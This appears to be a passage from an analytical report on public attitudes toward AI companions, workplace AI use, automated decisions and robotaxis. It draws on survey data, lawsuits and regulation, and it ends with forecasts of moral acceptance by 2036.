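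Romantic use is rarer, though estimates of it also vary. Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* found that 10% to 15% of young American adults in committed relationships had ongoing contact with an AI romantic companion. The sample was 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, according to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*. The figure therefore leaves out single people, the group forecasters most often imagine as users.

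*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Asking about acquaintances is sensible when the subject is embarrassing, but it makes the share who answer yes larger than the share who have had such a relationship. If 2% of students had had one, and each student knew whether ten others had, 20% would truthfully answer yes, because the chance that none of the 11 had is 0.98¹¹, or 80%.

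### What other people think of them

*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey that asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. For loneliness, 39% said hurt and 19% said help. The gap was similar for depression (36% to 17%) and smaller for stress (29% to 22%).

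The answers on loneliness differed by age. The last column counts only people who chose "hurt" or "help":

| Age | Hurt | Help | Not sure | Share saying "hurt" among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% |

Young adults look the most hostile in the second column mainly because fewer of them were unsure. Among people who took a side, the age groups differ by at most 11 points, even though adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support. The age gap on gay relations was much wider, which let acceptance rise as younger generations replaced older ones.

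Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group more likely to say "help" than "hurt" about loneliness (37% to 25%). Their interviews were only in English, so the result may not hold for Asian Americans who don't speak it.

The survey measured beliefs about harm, not moral acceptability. Someone may think drinking alone is bad for lonely people without thinking it immoral. The result still matters for a forecast because arguments about harm can persuade both liberals and conservatives.

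Users report less harm. In a poll of 496 Americans, Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) found that 10% said chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said more lonely, and 45% noticed no change. The other 40% had never used one. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after an interaction, and 16% said they felt worse. These reports probably make the technology look better than it is, because people who had a bad experience may have stopped using it. A person can also feel better each evening while becoming more isolated over a year.

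The young people in Gallup's survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others, as Gault notes, but the researchers could not tell whether the AI use caused the loneliness or the reverse. In most countries, the most common rating users gave the quality of the companionship was medium. The share who rated it high ranged from 12% in Poland to almost half in Australia.

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI when they were 18 to 25. Participants said their well-being had improved, that they had learned social skills, and that they now expected better treatment from future partners. They also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit and said it had left them less interested in dating people. Four made remarks suggesting that the companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. The sample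 is too small to show how common any of this is, but the interviews make it hard to sort companions into harmless and harmful ones, since one user may experience both effects.

British opinion is similarly divided. *The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance* (McStay and Bakir, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,073 adults. Respondents saw possible benefits, including less loneliness, but worried about emotional dependency, risks to children and chatbots that deceive by seeming human. Acceptance fell where users could not be sure whether a system had feelings or intentions of its own, the "moral threshold" of the title. Younger people were more open to companions than older people were. Most respondents wanted regulation.

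The worry about deception is awkward for developers because it grows as their products improve. A chatbot that expresses affection convincingly is more likely to deceive people than one that does it clumsily.

### What users tell other people

The stigma of online dating was clearest in what couples would admit about how they met, but there is little evidence of that kind for AI companions. The Elon survey had 80 multiple-choice questions for companion users, but none about whether they had told friends or family about the chatbot.

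In the same survey, 39% of users said they had told the chatbot things they would not tell other people. In written answers, users mentioned quarrels with partners, guilt, depression and thoughts of suicide. Several valued an AI because it would not judge them. Such conversations give users a second reason to keep their use private, besides any shame about the technology, because anyone who admits to confiding in a chatbot may have to explain what they talked about.

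People in committed relationships have a more obvious reason to hide an AI romance, since their partner might well regard it as infidelity. The Wheatley Institute called its report *Secret Soulmates*.

To work around this reticence, Chen and Hiniker interviewed people to build trust before asking for screenshots of their chats. They also let each person choose how to refer to the companion, so as not to sound dismissive. Three of the 16 participants still declined to share any chats. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities devoted to companions and by approaching people who had publicly described their relationships, so their participants are likely to be more open than the average user. People who have told nobody are almost impossible to recruit this way.

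If many users don't admit it to pollsters, the 4% who told Pew they use chatbots for companionship is an undercount. A list experiment could estimate by how much. Repeating it every few years would also show whether a rise in reported use came from more people using chatbots this way or from users being less embarrassed to say so.

### Lawsuits, rules and a bankruptcy

In October 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with one of them. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed. Other families sued, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the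 cases. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which is not sold as a companion.

New York and California responded with laws specific to AI companions. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's, which took effect in January 2026, adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. The following month, senators from both parties introduced a bill that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

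These laws restrict AI companions but could also make them more respectable. A rule about what a companion must tell adult users implies that adults may have one. "Insurable interest" laws similarly restricted life insurance while making it more respectable. The American rules seem to be moving toward treating companions like alcohol, as legal for adults but hazardous for children.

Regulation did not prevent the bankruptcy of Character.AI, the best-known AI companion company. It had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after a peak valuation of more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer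 had won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, about 3% of its peak valuation, subject to court approval. The service is to keep running, and the buyer will receive adult users' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

The bankruptcy is weak evidence about demand for companionship, because most people get it elsewhere. Rainie and Husser found that 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, while 8% had used Character.AI and only 1% used it more than any other chatbot. Companion use is also easier to hide on a general-purpose chatbot, because someone who sees ChatGPT on a colleague's phone can't tell whether it is for work or for companionship.

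### How well the online-dating analogy holds

AI companions resemble online dating in some ways. Both were legal from the start, spread through phones, appealed first to people poorly served by existing ways of meeting others, and embarrassed some of their users. But they also differ in four ways that matter for a forecast of acceptance.

The stigma of online dating concerned how couples met, but the relationships that followed were of a kind their families already approved of. Even the Italian students who thought worse of couples from Tinder rated those couples' feelings as no less real. An AI companion replaces a human relationship, and many people doubt that having one is a relationship at all. Utah Policy reports that Jason Carroll of the Wheatley Institute calls interactions with AI companions "counterfeit" because the affection runs only one way. A user quoted by Elon University similarly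 said that giving to others is an important part of real relationships and that an AI gains nothing from its user's feelings about it.

That is an objection of principle, so making chatbots more capable would not resolve it. It is much weaker against uses meant to help with human relationships, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation or talking to a chatbot after a divorce until ready to date again. If people come to accept companions, they will probably accept these uses first.

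Couples who had met online were good publicity for online dating, because their friends could see how the relationships turned out. A man who is less lonely because of a chatbot has nothing comparable to show, and his friends may credit the improvement to something else. Failures, however, reach the courts and the newspapers. People without an AI companion will therefore hear mostly about cases that went wrong, however common those cases are.

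Social media may partly make up for this. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants started after seeing recommendations from influencers or from people in AI relationships. But those posts tend to reach people who are already curious, whereas the guests at a cousin's wedding also include skeptics.

Teenagers are among the heaviest users of AI companions, and the best-known victims were 14 and 16. Dating sites also had dangers, including fraud and assault, but their typical user was an adult looking for another adult. The fall in approval of sports betting shows that opinion can sour quickly once evidence of harm accumulates, even while use is growing.

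This is the easiest of the four differences to remove. If age checks worked and the deaths stopped, the objection would lose much of its force, as fears about the health of IVF babies did. But an adults-only rule is hard to enforce when the companion is an ordinary chatbot that children also use for homework.

An AI companion stays under its developer's control, whereas two people who meet on an app can exchange phone numbers and delete it. The companion runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can alter it, withdraw it or sell the record of every conversation. Replika's users discovered this in 2023, when the company changed the chatbot's behavior after the Italian order. Chen and Hiniker review research in which users experienced the sudden withdrawal of a model as betrayal, or even as the death of someone irreplaceable. In their own study, relationships often ended when the companion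 lost its continuity.

The attorneys general who objected to the sale of Character.AI's chats were reacting to the same dependence on a company, as were those who urged 23andMe's customers to delete their genetic data. Users could avoid it by running a freely downloadable model on their own computers, though few people now have the equipment or patience. The complaint is also about how companies sell companions, so it could persist as a demand for better consumer protection without lowering anyone's opinion of the users.

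On three of the four points, online dating had an advantage that AI companions lack and are unlikely to gain soon. Its history is still useful as an upper estimate of how fast opinion of AI companions might improve.

### A forecast for 2036

The checkable version of the online-dating prediction was that by May 2036 at least 60% of American adults would call a chatbot romance morally acceptable for an unmarried adult. The starting point for a projection is uncertain because Pew's question was about harm. A low estimate is 20%, about the share who said chatbots help lonely people. Leaving out everyone who did not take a side gives 33%, which is also close to the 31% who accept pornography. A generous estimate is 45%, on the assumption that many people think a chatbot romance is unwise but nobody else's business. The table projects each of these ten years ahead at four rates from the American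 surveys:

| Rate taken from | Log-odds a year | Starting at 20% | Starting at 33% | Starting at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating, 2005–2015 | +0.073 | 34% | 51% | 63% |
| Gay or lesbian relations, 2001–2026 | +0.036 | 26% | 41% | 54% |
| Median of Gallup's 20 behaviors | +0.007 | 21% | 35% | 47% |
| Changing one's gender, 2021–2026 | −0.066 | 11% | 20% | 30% |

Only one of the 12 projections reaches 60%, and it combines the highest starting level with the fastest rate. To get from 33% to 60% by 2036, acceptance would have to rise by 0.11 a year in log-odds, 1.5 times as fast as approval of online dating rose. A reasonable range for 2036 is 20% to 50%, and the chance of reaching 60% is probably no better than one in ten. The top row deserves less weight than the others because of the differences between AI companions and online dating.

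The forecast depends about as much on the share of people who accept AI companions today as on the choice of historical precedent. One poll measuring that share now would narrow the range more than another dozen historical cases. The largest risk to the forecast, in either direction, is a sudden shift in opinion like the jump in concern about AI after the release of ChatGPT. Roughly four in ten Americans told Pew they were not sure how chatbots affect lonely people or thought they neither help nor hurt, so many people could still be persuaded.

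Experts expect use to grow much faster than this. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted that 15% of adults would use AI daily for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships by 2030, up from about 6%. That is a rise of about 0.20 a year in log-odds. The share of new couples who met online rose by about 0.26 a year in its first decade, so the predicted growth is fast but has a precedent.

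The expert panel's forecast for use is compatible with a low forecast for approval, since use can far exceed approval, as it has for pornography. The panel also defines companionship broadly. Pew found that only 4% of American adults ever use chatbots for companionship, which is less than the 6% whom the panel took to be daily users in 2025. Most of that 6% must be seeking advice, comfort or conversation, and the share could reach 15% by 2030 without any increase in the number of people who would call a chatbot their partner.

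## AI agents and automated decisions

People who dislike AI companions can ignore them, and most people can ignore AI agents too. Someone who objects to a machine booking a holiday can still book it themselves, though some firms require their staff to use AI. Automated decisions are harder to avoid, because an employer, lender or court chooses the machine and the people affected rarely have a say. Accepting agents mainly means tolerating the people who use them, but automated decisions have to seem fair, even to the people they go against.

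### How people judge colleagues who use AI

Most of the evidence on agents comes from the workplace, where people already hand over writing, coding and analysis to AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people, all of which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 participants imagined doing a task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. The AI group expected colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone about it.

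The second experiment suggested they were right to worry. Another 1,215 people rated invented employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. These raters judged the AI users lazier, less competent and less independent than the other two groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

In the third study, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who did. In the fourth, 1,006 people assessed candidates for either a manual task, such as taking notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalized emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital task, and participants thought AI users were slightly better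 suited to it.

Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment that the software company ran in spring 2026, in which 961 American office workers read the same email summarizing a business proposal. Some also read a note disclosing that the writer had used AI, and they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project. When the note said that AI had helped the team and client, 51% would recommend the writer, compared with 43% when it said that AI had saved the writer time.

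In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers of identical code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. In *The AI Penalty*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) found across 13 studies with 4,956 participants that people also paid less to workers who used AI, including real gig workers.

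Some people will give up money to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people to count emojis in a grid, with or without help from a language model. They then gave 491 British adults 40 pence each, which they could spend to destroy the £1 bonus of someone who had counted correctly. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus. On average, participants spent about seven pence to destroy 36% of the bonus of people who had used the model for every task. Participants destroyed more of the bonus when the person had used AI for more tasks.

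Some players in games like this destroy money for no apparent reason, but that can't explain why the punishment rose with AI use. Niszczota and Grützner attribute the rise to a belief that rewards should follow effort. If they are right, the penalty should be largest where people compete for the same pay or credit, and small when someone uses an agent to order groceries. The kind of task also matters. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticized using AI to write code or organize schedules much less than using it for social tasks that bind people together. A better chatbot wouldn't remove the objection to handing over a social task, because the complaint is that the person didn't care enough to do it themselves.

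These judgments affect how people work. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to categorize images with the help of AI recommendations. A specialist would assess their work and help decide who got a second, better-paid job. When the freelancers knew that the specialist could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, although Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only expected accuracy. Some of the freelancers later served as evaluators, with their own pay at stake, and they treated three extra uses of the AI's advice as slightly worse than one wrong answer.

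### Disclosure and trust

People in relationships with chatbots can often keep quiet about it, but workers increasingly face rules that require them to disclose their use of AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people and found that trust fell every time someone admitted using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less if he used it for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if it disclosed AI use in its advertisements, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it. It fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

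In a follow-up reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from its managing director dismissing a coworker. Half also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in him was 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but with so few participants the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87. A replication found a similar pattern.

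People can be punished even when they deny using AI. In the experiment by Niszczota and Grützner, participants destroyed more of the bonus of people who said they had never used the model than of people whose records showed that they hadn't. Office workers who truthfully say they don't use AI may therefore also attract suspicion, at least where colleagues assume that everyone uses it.

Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use strikes people as unusual, which prompts them to question the person's commitment and sincerity. They may stop doing so as AI use becomes routine. *Inspired or entitled?* makes the related argument that using AI reveals less about a person as the tools become standard. If so, the penalty would be a temporary result of novelty.

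The evidence that the stigma fades with familiarity is mixed. Reif and colleagues found that frequent AI users were less likely to call other users lazy, but Reimann says that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Both may be right, since someone can think a colleague hard-working and still have less trust in a letter written with AI. Atlassian's figures are more discouraging, because the 24-point penalty existed when nearly everyone already used AI. In its accompanying survey of 1,006 office workers, 94% had used AI at work in the past month, and most were open about it with managers and peers.

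Atlassian found that the laziness penalty almost disappeared in workplaces that celebrate AI. That supports the idea that the stigma depends on local custom, but the company didn't assign people to workplaces at random, and people who like AI may seek out such employers. Atlassian also sells software with AI features, so it has an interest in concluding that companies should celebrate AI.

### Users' own doubts, and what they hand over

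Many users share the suspicion that AI is a shortcut. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed 1,505 American adults in May 2026, including 1,163 users of language models. Among the users, 51% said they felt lazy or that they were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, 39% sometimes felt they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated. But more users said AI had improved their skills than said it had harmed their skills. For example, 42% said it had improved their critical thinking, and 8% said it had made it worse.

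Users already let chatbots influence their choices. In the same survey, 76% had used one for product research, 43% had used one for major decisions, and 29% said one had played a part in a big financial decision. One in five users had built a custom agent, and among those under 30 the share was 36%. Yet two-thirds checked AI answers against other sources, and half had stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed poorly.

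Letting software spend money is a much bigger commitment than asking it for advice. In the ratings by Eriksson and colleagues, people found AI that orders groceries much more acceptable than AI that manages personal finances, which most of them called risky. A mistaken grocery order costs little, so the resistance to AI managing finances looks like a performance objection, which could fade if agents make few mistakes or the companies behind them refund losses.

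People are also more comfortable with other people's use of agents than with their own. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 American adults about 12 uses of chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals, such as detecting a parent's fall or giving directions to a confused visitor. They asked participants to assume that the agent did the job at least as well as an average person. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' gladness that a service existed for others averaged 0.20 higher than their willingness to seek it out themselves. The gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.23 across the 12 uses.

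Some of this gap comes from a lack of need, as Mathur and colleagues acknowledge, since few people have an elderly parent at risk of falling. The sample was also small and recruited online. Still, the result is the reverse of repugnance, in which people object to what others do. It suggests that private uses of agents may become morally acceptable well before most people adopt them. The punishments in the emoji experiment don't contradict this, because those participants were judging someone paid for effort that person hadn't made.

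### Decisions that people can't refuse

Americans were skeptical of automated decisions long before ChatGPT. In 2018, Pew Research Center asked whether four uses of computer programs were acceptable:

| Use of a computer program | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk that people up for parole will reoffend | 42% | 56% |
| Screening job applicants' résumés | 41% | 57% |
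| Analyzing videos of job interviews | 32% | 67% |
| Scoring people's finances from many kinds of consumer data | 31% | 68% |

The last figure suggests that routine use of automated decisions doesn't guarantee their acceptance. American lenders had by then relied on general-purpose credit scores for almost 30 years, which they could do without borrowers' approval as long as people kept applying for loans. Pew's question described a broader use of data than an ordinary credit score, which may explain some of the hostility, but decades of borrowing based on credit scores had not made people comfortable with extending the practice.

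A Pew survey from December 2022 found that Americans object more to AI in hiring when it has more authority. They opposed letting AI review applications by 41% to 28%, with the rest unsure, but opposed letting it make the final decision by 71% to 7%. Two-thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help decide whom to hire. Many people evidently doubt that equal treatment is enough, since 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way and only 15% thought it would be worse.

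In a follow-up, Schilke and Reimann asked people about a manager who had used ChatGPT to shortlist candidates and analyzed the answers of the 76 who objected. One said the manager wasn't doing her job properly because she wasn't paying attention to all the candidates herself. Another complained that this approach failed "to see the real person beneath." Because the analysis covered only people who objected, it gives some idea of why people are uncomfortable but doesn't show how common the discomfort is.

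People can avoid an employer that automates hiring by applying elsewhere, so automated hiring imposes less on them than automated sentencing. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) suggests that language models may affect hiring most by changing who applies, before any screening takes place. If the people most reluctant to be screened this way don't apply, a company that surveys its applicants will overestimate how many people accept its methods.

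Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez!*, examined two ideals that conflict when a machine acts as a judge. A machine might apply the same rules to everyone, but it can't understand a defendant's feelings and motives as a person might. In an experiment with 793 Swiss students, both considerations affected how permissible they thought it was for AI to decide criminal cases. Students who most valued contact and solidarity with others were particularly skeptical because AI lacks empathy. Making AI more consistent would therefore address only one of the two concerns. The students were young, educated and trusted their courts, so people who expect a biased human judge might weigh the two differently.

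In medicine, patients object to AI even when a doctor remains in charge. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* describes an experiment in which 1,030 people assessed advertisements for invented family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Younger participants reacted more strongly, so there is little reason to expect the objection to fade as younger patients replace older ones.

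The preference for human decisions is weaker in some settings. In one experiment, researchers told 329 people that either a lecturer or an AI had assigned their university course topics, using the same information. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, it made no difference which had decided. This may be because a course topic matters much less than a job or a prison sentence.

Workers have also tolerated lower pay from an AI manager, which is harder to explain by low stakes. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 workers did repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture. The AI gave lower performance ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. People reacted less emotionally to a machine's judgment, and Dong and colleagues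 warn that this could make exploitation easier. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that workers approve of automated management, since they may say little about it at work even if they would object strongly to it in a poll.

### Driverless cars as a test of exposure

Driverless taxis involve both kinds of acceptance, because passengers choose to ride in them while pedestrians and other drivers have to share the road with them. They are the best available test of whether living with an AI system changes people's opinion of it, because they appeared in some cities years before others.

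National surveys in the United States show no steady improvement in attitudes toward self-driving cars. In annual surveys by AAA, the American motorists' organization, the share of drivers who said they were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, and was still 61% in 2025. Few of the drivers surveyed had ever seen such a car, so the figures mostly reflect news coverage. Broderick (2026) reports in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans may be warming to robotaxis but that many aren't ready to give up control of the car completely.

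San Francisco, where Waymo launched its commercial robotaxi service in 2023, is very different. Support for autonomous vehicles among residents rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). In log-odds, support rose by about 0.5 a year, twice the rate for Stockholm's congestion charge. GrowSF is an advocacy group that wants the city to expand access to the cars, but question framing alone is unlikely to explain a swing this large. A 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll also found largely positive views, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*.

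Exposure is the obvious explanation, and it fits the reasons people gave. Among supporters, 30% said the cars drove more safely than people, and 18% that the service was dependable or efficient (GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025)). But a good deal else changed in those two years:

- The company with the worst reputation left. Cruise, Waymo's main rival, had been involved in several highly publicized incidents. California suspended its permits in October 2023, weeks after GrowSF's first poll, and its owner later closed the service. Some of the opposition in 2023 was probably to Cruise.
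- Safety data appeared. In May 2025 GrowSF's *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025) publicized a study of crash reductions that a scientific journal had accepted.
- Residents became happier with the city in general. The share who thought it was going in the right direction rose from 36% in February 2025 to over 50% that July (GrowSF's *San Francisco's Vibes* (2025)).
- Politicians embraced the cars. City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie welcomes autonomous vehicles to Market Street* presents their arrival on the main downtown street as part of the area's revival.

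No poll can separate these influences, which all pushed opinion the same way. A later power cut, on December 20, 2025, pushed the other way by stranding more than 1,500 Waymo cars at dark intersections and in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand (SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*). The Chronicle's poll suggests that approval held up after the outage.

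Cities with less exposure remain warier. In Los Angeles County, where the cars are newer, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed between February and May 2026 had recently used an autonomous taxi, and most doubted that the cars were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). Torontonians were willing to let Waymo test its cars, but only with a human driver behind the wheel (Wilson (2026), *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most uneasy about driverless cars, at 73%. These comparisons fit the idea that exposure reduces wariness, though San Francisco is also richer and has more technology workers than most cities.

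People may come to like a service without liking the company or the consequences. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) shows that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) reports that an analysis of answers from 4,631 American adults found widespread fear that robotaxis would destroy jobs and widen inequality. A perfect safety record wouldn't remove that fear, and could increase it by helping robotaxis spread.

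### A forecast for agents

The best comparison for AI agents that run private errands is IVF in 1978, which a majority approved of before almost anyone had used it. IVF offered an obvious benefit, and the people who chose it bore most of the risk. The same is true of agents that order groceries or book trains. The high rating for grocery ordering and people's tendency to be glad that agents exist for others suggest that approval is already common. There is perhaps an 85% chance that by 2036 at least 60% of American adults will say it is morally acceptable to let an AI agent do routine shopping and booking. Approval of agents that manage savings will probably lag until people trust them not to make expensive mistakes.

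The closest precedent for the stigma of using AI at work is the instant-coffee study, because the accusation was also laziness. That 44-point penalty disappeared within 20 years, so half of the stigma of using AI might fade in ten. But this estimate is likely too optimistic, because it relies on a single precedent that is remembered because the stigma faded. Contempt for online daters declined more slowly. The share of internet users who called them desperate fell by about a third between 2005 and 2015, from 29% to 19%.

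The 24-point penalty in Atlassian's experiment would fall to 12 points in 2036 if it faded like the stigma of instant coffee, and to 16 if it faded like contempt for online daters. The chance that it will be below 12 then is about 40%. This estimate is not higher mainly because the penalty was so large when 94% of office workers used AI. People will probably object to AI in apologies, condolences and dismissal letters for longer, because they expect the sender to have made an effort.

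### A forecast for automated decisions

Two decisions about job applicants show the range. Pew's 2018 figure of 41% gives a starting point for screening résumés. The 2022 survey gives the same share among people who took a side, which suggests that opinion hadn't moved much. For letting AI make the final hiring decision, the starting point is 7%. The table assumes that neither figure has changed since and projects each of them ten years ahead:

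| Rate taken from | Log-odds a year | Screening résumés, 2036 | Final hiring decision, 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm's congestion charge | 0.24 | 88% | 45% |
| Online dating | 0.073 | 59% | 14% |
| Median of Gallup's 20 behaviors | 0.007 | 43% | 7% |

Stockholm's congestion charge is a poor precedent for automated hiring, although both were imposed on people who hadn't asked for them. Drivers could see that the roads were clearer, and residents voted on whether to keep the charge, whereas rejected job applicants see no benefit from a faster shortlist and have no vote. San Francisco's robotaxis are also a poor guide, because people who disliked them could still watch them drive safely.

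For final decisions on hiring, sentencing or parole, the median of the behaviors Gallup tracks is a better reference class, because much of the objection is that a person should listen and take responsibility. More accurate AI wouldn't answer that objection, and other objections of principle have often lasted for decades. Approval of AI making the final hiring decision will very probably still be below 20% in 2036. For résumé screening, where more of the objection is about mistakes, a reasonable forecast is 40% to 55% approval, with about a one in ten chance of exceeding 60%.

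The number of automated decisions could grow much faster than approval of them, as happened with credit scoring, because organizations can adopt them without the consent of the people they judge. Guaranteeing that a person will review a decision on request may be the quickest way to raise approval. Torontonians' willingness to accept a self-driving car with a driver in it suggests how much difference human oversight can make.
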